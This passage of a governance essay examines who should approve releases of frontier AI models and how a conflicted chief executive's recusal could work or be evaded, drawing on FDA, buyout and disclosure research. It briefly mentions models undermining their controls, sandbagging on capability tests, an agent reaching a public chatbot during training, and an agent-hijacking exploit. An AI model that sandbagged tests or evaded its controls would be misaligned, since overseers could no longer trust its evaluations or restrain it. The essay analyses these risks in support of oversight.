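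A nonprofit can also have an interest in the decision. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has a large shareholding in OpenAI. A trust with no shares would avoid that problem, but it would still be hard to hold to account because the public it is meant to protect cannot remove careless trustees. If the trust is a charity, a state attorney general can step in, but probably only after something has gone badly wrong.

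### An internal safety officer

A senior employee with the authority to block a model would see test results as they arrive and could stop a dangerous experiment within minutes. That matters most during training and internal deployment, when a part-time committee may not know that a decision is needed.

The safety officer is the least independent candidate. Safety officers have careers and colleagues at the company, and often own its stock. Anthropic, for instance, gave the job in 2024 to a co-founder who owns almost as many shares as its chief executive.

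Fear of dismissal may matter even more. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz says the reason OpenAI gave involved improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration, and he leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

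The US Federal Reserve requires a large bank's chief risk officer to report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. An AI developer could go further and let only its independent directors dismiss the safety officer or set the officer's pay. That would make the officer a much better safeguard, but the officer would still be an employee with shares in the company and friends who work there. The officer seems best suited to ordering emergency stops, while someone else decides whether work can resume.

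### Outside assessors

Outside specialist organisations can bring technical skill and may find problems that the company's staff have stopped noticing. In September 2026 Anthropic promised such evaluators the same access as its own employees, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of what it calls embedded assessments.

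Apollo Research has the largest role described in detail. It will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether training rewarded models for undermining their controls, whether tests can provoke that behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. They can read relevant code, datasets and reasoning records, and query versions of a model saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

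METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI were still negotiating a further assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

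Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo and Goodfire will be paid, while METR and Transluce will not, though they may accept computing credits. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the developer has a reason besides payment to stay on good terms with it.

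OpenAI keeps much of the control over access under its agreement with Apollo. It selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee outside that group approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable.

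Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect those conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but readers might not learn what the employee said. Transluce's terms are stricter in one respect, because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

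These terms are better than those METR had earlier in the year. METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of its criticism.

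OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Her description may well be true, but it does not answer the complaint about the pledge. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". An employee who could use only some of those resources and talk only to approved colleagues would not consider that employee-like access.

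Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer can offer more. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions. But Anthropic's other evaluators work under more restrictive terms, and those in its lowest tier of access need its approval to publish. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess, a stricter standard than either company applies to its chief executive.

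None of these organisations decides whether a model is released, however good their access. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described third-party assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards. In the November agreements, the work closest to a threshold decision is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, which would look at how test results affect releases. Mowshowitz points out that none of the first assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

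Assessors probably should not have the final decision. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings of the tests. Somebody has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, and being skilled at testing models does not give an assessor any special right to make that choice for the public. If assessors could block releases, a developer that could still choose its assessor might also favour the most lenient one.

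Assessors could provide the information that an independent committee lacks. The SSC will receive their full reports and can talk to them directly, which may be the most useful part of the November arrangement. The committee could also refuse to consider a release without an assessor's report, much as investors expect audited accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. The paper argues that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

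Time could also be a constraint. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers said these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

### A public authority

If a dangerous model could harm people who have never dealt with the developer, a public authority has the best claim to decide on their behalf. It does not share in the developer's profits. A legislature could empower it to demand documents, forbid a release and punish a company that released the model anyway. The authority could also apply the same standard to every developer, so a cautious company would not lose customers to a careless one.

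OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, it wrote that whether to proceed with AI that improves itself without human help must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. But an authority that evaluates models would still only be assessing them unless it could also refuse a release.

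Public bodies can be technically competent. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent to produce an attack that succeeded about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

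But a voluntary tester depends on the developer's cooperation and timetable. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that they worked. That may have been true, but the public had to rely on the company's word. A body with the power to refuse approval could have insisted on finishing the test.

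The American government seems unlikely to create such a body soon. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies announced in September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments. Even with no shares to gain from, government officials could be under pressure to approve a powerful model, because a government may want it quickly for its own reasons, such as military advantage or economic growth.

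### Could the stockholders vote?

A vote of the disinterested stockholders works when the conflicted person gains at the other stockholders' expense, because the voters then have a strong reason to guard against it. Such a vote is a weaker safeguard against a release that is profitable but dangerous, because all the stockholders benefit from it.

In the earlier example, a $200 billion developer's early release carries a 1% risk of a $1 trillion accident. The release raises the expected value of every stockholder's shares by 1.97%. If the chief executive's 2% of the shares are excluded from the vote, the holders of the other 98% still have the same incentive to approve. Some stockholders may also have interests that the chief executive lacks. For example, a cloud company may both invest in the developer and sell it computing.

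Large investment funds are a partial exception, because they also own shares in other companies that an accident might damage. A fund that owns 5% of the developer has a share of the expected gain worth about $197 million. If half the accident's damage fell on other companies in which the fund also owned 5%, its expected loss there would be $250 million, so it should vote against the release. The same is true whenever those companies would bear more than about 39% of the damage. *McRitchie* would not prevent such a vote, since it concerned directors' duties, and stockholders may generally vote as they like. But this calculation omits deaths and injuries that do not reduce the value of the fund's holdings, and a developer that has not yet listed its shares may have few such investors.

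Stockholders would also need to know what the tests found. Some of that information could help an attacker, and a listed company could not share it with thousands of stockholders without in effect publishing it. Leaving it out would undermine the vote, because Delaware judges give weight to a stockholder vote only if it was informed, a rule that worked against the defendants in *Dodiya*.

A stockholder vote would also delay the decision. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholder meeting, and a listed company usually needs several weeks to prepare the documents and collect votes. OpenAI released Astra in less time than that, and decisions about internal tests, such as the one to resume cyber evaluations after the July server crash, can take only days.

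A vote on the standing procedure would avoid most of these difficulties. Stockholders could approve a rule barring the chief executive from authorising a model above a stated level, and they would not need secret test results to judge it. They might also be more willing to accept limits before they know which release the rule will delay. But they would still vote as investors, so they would probably prefer a procedure that protects the company from ruin to one that fully protects everyone else.

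A company could also create a special class of shares with no economic rights and a veto over specified releases. Delaware law allows a charter to require one class of stock to approve particular actions. A few trustees could hold the shares, read the evaluations under confidentiality agreements and vote within days. Anthropic's existing special class is different because its holders elect directors. Leaving the veto to trustees would keep the evaluations confidential and the decision fast, but other investors would not be consulted. The trustees would also need the same expertise and staff as any other trust committee.

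### The case for leaving the decision with the chief executive

Recusal also has drawbacks. A chief executive hears from the safety team, the security team, the sales staff and the government, and may be the only person who sees how their concerns fit together. Outside directors who meet every few weeks could easily misread a test result or overlook a practical way to make a release safer. A chief executive can also act within an hour if a model starts attacking other people's computers.

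Responsibility can be easier to assign when one person decides. If a committee approves a model that causes a disaster, each member can blame the majority or the experts who advised the committee. Everyone knows who the chief executive is, and the board can dismiss that person. This argument would be stronger if companies said who made each decision, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-6 Astra.

The most serious objection to recusal is that the chief executive may be the most cautious person involved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have also proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to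 pass an agreed capability limit. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

This is real evidence, though it comes mostly from the companies themselves. OpenAI's pause followed a series of embarrassing incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during training, so a chief executive with purely commercial motives might also have paused. The proposed limits would bind competitors too, which makes them easier to support than unilateral restraint. Anthropic's delay is more impressive if its explanation is accurate. None of the three examples shows what an executive would do if a competitor were about to take the company's customers and the safety evidence were mixed.

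A conflict rule would defeat its purpose if it excluded a worried chief executive and let a less worried committee approve the model. Directors may know less about the danger, or may fear stockholders' anger more than a popular founder does. The rule should therefore limit the chief executive's power to approve a model, but leave him or her free to advise the committee and to block the model.

### Testifying without voting, stopping without approving

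The company can still use the chief executive's knowledge by treating him or her as a witness. The chief executive would disclose any interest in the release, submit a written recommendation, answer the committee's questions, and leave before the members deliberate. The committee would hear from the safety staff separately, because employees are unlikely to contradict their boss in front of the directors.

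The company can still let the chief executive act on safety concerns by granting a one-way veto. It would release a model only if the committee approved it and the chief executive did not object. The chief executive could also withdraw a released model or pause internal use without waiting for a meeting.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chief executive and the committee would each wrongly approve a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve it only 4% of the time. If the committee got all its information from the chief executive, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could approach 20%. The veto therefore works best when the committee has its own source of evidence, such as the embedded assessors. The veto also blocks more safe models. If each would wrongly block 10% of safe models, again independently, together they would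 block 19%.

The veto relies on the assumption that a mistaken delay usually does less harm than a mistaken release. That is often true, since a company can release a model next month but cannot undo an attack the model has already helped with. But a delay may leave an older, less safe model in use. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Holding Astra back would have avoided new dangers from its greater abilities, but it would also have kept customers on a model that was easier to misuse.

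A chief executive could also abuse the veto. One who is due to receive stock options next month has a reason to delay a launch until the company has set their exercise price, because the options gain value if a successful launch then raises the share price. The company could require written reasons for a veto and let its disinterested directors review any that lasts longer than, say, 60 days. They should be able to lift the veto only if the safety committee has approved the release, since the review would otherwise let them bypass the committee.

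### When the committee does not reach a decision

A company also has to decide what happens if its committee is split, cannot assemble a quorum or runs out of time. Suppose a four-member committee splits evenly over whether to release a model. A resolution needs a majority, so neither a motion to approve the release nor a motion to halt it can pass. The company then cannot release the model if it needs the committee's approval, but it can if the committee only has the power to halt a release.

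Absences matter in the same way. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, three of the four members must attend to make a quorum. If one is ill and another stays away because of shares in a chip supplier, the remaining two cannot act. If the committee's only power is to halt releases, it could not stop the model, and the recusal would have helped the release go ahead. The board can reduce this risk by naming alternates in advance, after checking their interests too.

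The default also affects how managers behave before the meeting. If silence allows a release to proceed, they lose nothing by sending a 300-page report on Friday for a Monday launch. If silence blocks the release, they have a strong reason to send the report early and answer questions quickly. The company's own staff control most of the timetable, so it makes sense for the company to bear the consequences of delay.

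OpenAI's public statements do not describe a single default. In 2024 it gave the SSC power to delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's concerns, which suggests that releases proceed unless the committee objects. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. That is closer to a default of stopping unless the developer shows that continuing is safe, although OpenAI presented full safety cases (complete, evidence-based arguments about risk) as a goal it had not yet reached. In describing its newer stage-by-stage safety reviews, OpenAI also does not explain what happens if the reviewers disagree. Other developers leave similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found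 that they retained discretion at key decision points.

If a release could not go ahead without the committee's approval, timid members could block it by never meeting, without having to defend their decision. A deadline would help, as long as missing it did not count as approval. The committee might have 14 days from receiving a complete report to decide and give its reasons. If it failed to, the decision would pass to the other disinterested directors, and the model would stay at its current stage in the meantime. If there were too few disinterested directors, the decision could pass to the trustees of a special class of shares.

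The default of no should apply only to steps that could increase danger, such as a wider release, more computer access or weaker monitoring. Nobody should need a quorum to shut down a model or fix a security flaw. For a training run, the company would have to keep committee members on call, because waiting for the next quarterly meeting could leave thousands of expensive chips idle and give everyone involved a reason to evade the rule.

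## Does removing conflicted people change decisions?

In the fields that researchers have studied, removing conflicted people usually changes decisions a little and occasionally a lot. AI is not one of those fields, and there seems to be no published trial of recusal in threshold decisions. A study would have to establish who made each decision, what they stood to gain and what evidence they had, but developers publish little of this. Under Amazon's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, worrying test results go to the head of the model development team, among others, and senior leaders review the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". Outsiders cannot tell which of those leaders gain from a release, or what each of them recommended. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), it is also unclear which consequential decisions developers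 will leave to humans as AI agents do more of the work.

The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested are the closest thing to direct evidence, but nobody outside the company knows what its chief executive would have decided in those cases.

### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The experts meet in public, hear from the manufacturer and vote, and the agency then makes its own decision. Many of the experts consult for drug companies or own shares in them. A member whose finances the meeting could affect must not take part, unless the agency grants a waiver because it needs the person's expertise or considers the interest too small to matter. Recusals are uncommon. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 15 among 496 invitations to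 meetings of the committees that review opioids.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined what would have happened if the FDA had excluded everyone with a conflict. They read the transcripts of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that at least one voter declared a conflict at 73% of them. For 76 meetings with a clear yes-or-no vote on a product, they recounted the votes without the conflicted members where there were conflicts. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4, but the majority stayed on the same side every time.

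The 31 meetings make the bias look larger than it was. If a committee votes 13 to 0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, removing them cuts the margin by three votes even if they judged the drug exactly as their colleagues did. Comparing members within the same meeting is more informative. Those with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). If 60% of the other members voted yes, about 66% of the conflicted ones would. Three conflicted members on a committee of 13 would then together add less than a fifth of a yes vote on average, so it is not surprising that removing them did not change the outcomes.

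The bias was clearest among members with ties to a competitor of the manufacturer, who were 20% more likely to vote for the drug. Ties to the manufacturer itself had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings could be used to test this. The FDA may already have screened out the worst of these conflicts. It is also possible that people who work with drug companies generally think well of new drugs. In that case, a rule that excluded only people with a stake in the product would leave some of the bias in place.

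Recounting the votes without conflicted members also cannot show how the others would have voted if those members had never spoken. Excluding their votes can change the outcome when a committee is closely divided. Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 meeting, outside their sample, on three painkillers suspected of causing heart problems. Members who had taken consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, while the other members cast 56% of theirs in favor. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

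*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the manufacturer were more likely to vote for its drug than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. The ratio was 4.97 for members who sat on advisory boards only for the manufacturer. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, these ratios would imply chances of about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the manufacturer and its competitors showed no clear bias.

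An AI company's chief executive is more like the members with exclusive ties, since most of his or her wealth and reputation usually depends on one developer. But the study was observational. A manufacturer may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, and those experts might have voted yes anyway.

### What exclusion can cost

Later research has made the case for exclusion less clear. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports a comparison by the law scholars Joseph Golec and James Cooper. Committees with a conflicted member backed 70.0% of drugs, and committees without one backed 69.1%. When the conflict favoured the drug, committees backed 80.0%, but the FDA approved 90.0% of the drugs in that group. Golec and Cooper inferred that conflicts rarely distort the outcome. Gaffney objects that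 they did not check whether the agency and the committees agreed on the same drugs, or which drugs later proved unsafe.

Congress created something closer to an experiment in 2007 by capping the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant. It removed the cap in 2012. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that effectively excluding conflicted members sharply reduced the committees' average expertise and, unexpectedly, led to more votes for approval. It also found that expertise predicted votes better than conflicts did. Other things about drug approval changed in those years, so the law may not explain the whole shift. Still, an AI company that replaced a conflicted expert with a disinterested novice could approve dangerous models more often.

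Some of that loss of expertise is probably avoidable. GAO reported in 2008 that the FDA and the industry sought the same leading experts, but that the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth and could have searched more widely. In Lurie and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. AI companies may find it harder to keep conflict rates low because few qualified reviewers have no ties to a developer.

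*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on members' votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who testify at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose their interests but does not require it, and manufacturers sometimes pay for their travel. A company that removed its chief executive from the vote could have a similar problem if everyone who briefed the committee still stood to gain from a release.

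In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) used meeting transcripts and a statistical model of how members learn from one another. They estimated that deliberation makes FDA committees significantly more accurate. Excluding a knowledgeable person from the discussion may therefore make a committee's decisions less accurate, even when that person is biased. This supports hearing a conflicted chief executive as a witness.

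Excluding conflicted people also matters less if someone else can disregard the committee's decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA usually followed its advisers from 2010 to 2021. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval. It also consulted committees less often over time.

Evidence from other medical panels adds little certainty. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which guidelines were 26% more likely to make a favourable recommendation when there were conflicts of interest. The confidence interval ran from 7% less likely to 69% more likely, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

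Organisations also may not follow their own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports that, of 41 organisations that said most members of their guideline panels must be free of conflicts, 25 issued at least one guideline for which a majority of the panel disclosed industry ties. A study that compared organisations by their written policies could therefore find no benefit from exclusion only because many of them did not carry it out.

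Some bodies regularly exclude people with conflicts of interest, including NICE, which decides whether treatments are good value for the health service in England. *The Political Sociology of NICE* reports that one NICE committee recorded 1,698 attendances, 222 declarations of a financial interest and 106 exclusions from 2009 to 2015. The committee evidently managed to work while excluding about half of those who declared an interest. We can't tell from these counts whether its recommendations would have been different if nobody had been excluded.

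### Committees and votes in buyouts

When a controlling stockholder buys out the other owners, researchers can measure the effect of conflict procedures by the price paid. If a special committee or a vote of the minority stockholders works, it should produce a higher price. But comparing deals with and without these protections would be misleading, because the controlling stockholder helps choose the procedure. One who plans a generous offer can accept a minority vote at little risk, while one who plans a low offer has a reason to avoid it. Deals with votes would then have higher prices even if the votes achieved nothing.

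Changes in the law reduce this problem because they affect many deals at once. In 2001, a Delaware judge ruled in *Siliconix* that a controlling stockholder could generally avoid fairness review by making a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from their owners. Mergers that achieved the same result still faced that review. Restrepo and Subramanian (2015) report in *The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes* that their earlier studies found minority stockholders gained less from tender offers than from mergers in the four years after the ruling. Gains were measured by how far the share price outperformed the market around the announcement. Restrepo compared deals from before and after the ruling and found that the gap appeared only afterwards.

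This is fairly good evidence that outside scrutiny protects people with less power. It is not conclusive, because tender offers also became more common after the ruling, and the stockholders who switched to them may have been the ones who planned to pay the least.

In 2005 another Delaware judge suggested, without ruling on the point, that either kind of buyout should receive lenient review only if it had both a committee and a minority vote. Restrepo and Subramanian collected all the buyouts of Delaware companies in the periods before (79) and after (66) that suggestion. The gap in gains disappeared in the later period, although about half of the mergers still had no minority vote. Subramanian had given an affidavit for the plaintiffs in the 2005 case.

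The courts adopted the same approach for mergers in the *MFW* litigation of 2013 and 2014. Restrepo (2018), in *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions*, found that minority votes then became the norm, but minority stockholders gained no more than before and deals did not fail significantly more often. He argues that fairness review had already been protecting the minority, so the new votes mostly replaced it. He calls the results preliminary because buyouts are rare and controlling stockholders could still choose their procedures.

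We can learn little from these results about special committees on their own, because most buyouts already had one before 2013. The results are also less reassuring for AI than they first appear. If procedures and judicial review are substitutes, a company can lose one without much harm as long as it has the other. But judges don't normally review the fairness of a threshold decision, so judicial review would not make up for a weak committee.

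Companies also seem to use these procedures mainly when the law rewards doing so. Restrepo and Subramanian (2026), in *Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative*, found that the share of buyouts with a minority shareholder vote fell from about 80% to about 45% after three court decisions in 2022 and 2023 unintentionally made such votes less attractive. They expect the share to recover after Delaware's 2025 reforms.

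### Data monitoring committees and ethics boards

Medical research has two institutions that resemble AI safety committees more closely, because their purpose is to prevent harm. One is the data monitoring committee, which reviews the results of a clinical trial while it is still running. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new drug, and the sponsor does not see how those patients compare with the rest. A separate statistician gives that comparison only to the committee, which usually consists of a few doctors and a statistician, none of whom has a stake in the drug. The committee meets at intervals, compares deaths and other harms, and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The trial's designers often set statistical limits for stopping in advance.

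The sponsor of a drug trial still makes the final decision, but it cannot easily influence the monitoring committee's recommendation when it has not seen the results. In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 people found that 82 patients taking Pfizer's experimental cholesterol drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the control group. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug, days after its chief executive had praised it to investors.

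The torcetrapib case shows that a company will sometimes give up a very valuable product on the advice of people who do not share its interest. It is harder to tell how often a committee changes the decision, because Pfizer might have stopped anyway if its own managers had seen the deaths. Comparing monitored trials with unmonitored ones would not answer this, since sponsors tend to set up committees for trials that are large or carry serious risks.

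AI companies could copy parts of this system by setting stopping rules before a training run and sending some test results to an independent committee first. Hiding the results from managers would be harder, because the engineers who train a model have to know how it behaves.

Research ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards, decide whether a study on people may begin. Under US federal rules, a board must have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review except to provide information the board requests. This is much stricter than Delaware's Section 144, which allows a conflicted director to join the discussion and vote. Officials at a university or hospital may reject a study the board has approved, but they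 may not approve one it has rejected.

The exclusion rule's effect is hard to measure because the rule applies to all boards that review federally funded research, which leaves no obvious comparison group. The rule also addresses the interests of individual members, but most members usually work for the university or hospital, which may want the grant and prestige that come with the study. A committee of an AI company's own directors would have a similar weakness even if none of them owned shares.

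### Does disclosure reduce bias or excuse it?

Disclosure is a simpler alternative to removing anyone. The chief executive would tell the committee about the interest and then argue for the release, and the members would allow for the bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this idea by asking people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they could exaggerate further, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

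The researchers suggest two reasons why disclosure can make advice more biased. An adviser who expects the listener to be sceptical may exaggerate to compensate. An adviser who has disclosed an interest may also feel entitled to pursue it, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that support both explanations.

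Critics reply that laboratory experiments leave out much of what keeps real advisers honest, such as feedback on their advice, sanctions and professional norms. Some experiments that include these influences have found that disclosure does less harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, answer that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They are defending Cain's earlier work, but their point is strong for AI, because a chief executive who favours a release may sincerely believe that the model is safe. Reputation may not solve the problem either. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins, but in a market where advisers had reputations to protect, and they conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse.

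Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, directors know the chief executive, can question the safety staff and may see after a few meetings whose forecasts were wrong. But part-time directors without their own staff may be unable to check a claim, and then must guess how much to discount it.

Disclosure also seems to do little to keep members with conflicts from taking part in decisions. In January 2002 the FDA began requiring committee members to disclose their interests in more detail at meetings on specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance with the main requirements rose to at least 94%, but the rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed.

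### Few releases and slow feedback

An FDA committee typically has around a dozen voters, so one biased member rarely decides the result. At OpenAI, one person makes the formal decision, subject to review by a committee. If a conflicted person has a 66% chance of approving a dangerous model and an unconflicted replacement has a 60% chance, recusal lowers the chance of approval by the full six percentage points. The drug studies may therefore understate the effect of recusal at an AI company, though they may overstate it if the replacement relies entirely on the chief executive's staff.

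Medicine and takeovers also produce enough decisions for researchers to find a pattern. Pham-Kanter studied 379 meetings, and even the small buyout studies covered dozens of deals. By contrast, OpenAI has publicly classed only one model as Critical for cybersecurity, and other developers use different thresholds and procedures.

Decisions about drugs and buyouts can also be checked later. Doctors report side effects after a drug goes on sale, and a buyout price can be compared with the market price from the day it is announced. But a dangerous AI release may cause no visible harm for years, or ever, in which case the company could learn little about its judgment from a safe-looking record. Suppose recusal cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1% per release. Researchers would need about 2,300 releases with recusal and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference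 by the usual statistical standard.

Without waiting for an accident, a company could check whether executives who own shares judge safety evidence differently from reviewers who do not. Before each release, it could ask both groups to assess the same evidence and record their answers before they talk to each other. If the executives consistently asked for fewer tests or accepted weaker safeguards, the company would still need outside assessors to help judge which group was right.

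## How could recusal be evaded?

Studies of drug committees and buyouts can only measure how recusal affects decisions that reach a committee. At an AI company, the chief executive or loyal staff could keep a decision from reaching the committee at all. They could also shape what the committee learns, or pressure its members and the employees who brief them. Some of this would be deliberate, but much of it could be unplanned, because a deadline is close or nobody has decided who should be told.

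### Keeping the decision away from the committee

A committee responsible for "safety and security" has no say over a matter that management treats as ordinary business. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, which could be classified as a sale or as a decision about who may use dangerous capabilities. A model can also fall outside a review because of how the company classifies it. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models, and a spokesperson explained that it was not a frontier model. That explanation was defensible, since OpenAI already had more capable models, but outsiders had no safety evidence to check.

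Recusal would be harder to evade if the committee decided what falls within its remit and regularly received a list of models in training, internal agents and large contracts. But the company's own staff would write the list, and a part-time director could easily miss the one important entry among eighty.

Staff can also classify a model below the threshold. OpenAI sets threshold scores in advance for its automated tests, and if a model stays below them, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that no further action is needed. The tests are supposed to use the model's strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses requests. A team short of time could skip some of these steps and honestly report a score that is too low. The model might also perform worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging.

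A series of small updates can also avoid committee review. OpenAI ordinarily requires no new safeguards for a model derived from one that stayed below its High level, unless it has reason to believe capability has risen significantly. Suppose a company reviews any update that raises a capability score by at least 10%, and then makes five updates that each raise it by 4%. The last model scores about 22% higher than the original, but no update triggered a review. If the company instead compared each version with the last one the committee reviewed, the third update would trigger a review.

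A company can classify a model as dangerous and still interpret narrowly what that classification requires. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of omitting safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. It did not believe this model could. The Midas Project's interpretation seems closer to the text, because the framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk but does not make it a condition of the safeguard for large-scale internal use.

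A company could automatically send the committee any model that scores close to a threshold, and let the committee settle ambiguous wording. These measures would work less well if management still chose the tests. Outside assessors could repeat a sample of the tests, though they would need enough time and access to get the model's best performance.

### Rewriting the rules

An executive who is recused from deciding whether a model crosses a threshold may still be able to change the threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on proposed amendments, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides, as they do for releases. A recusal rule that covered only decisions about individual models would still let the chief executive decide on amendments.

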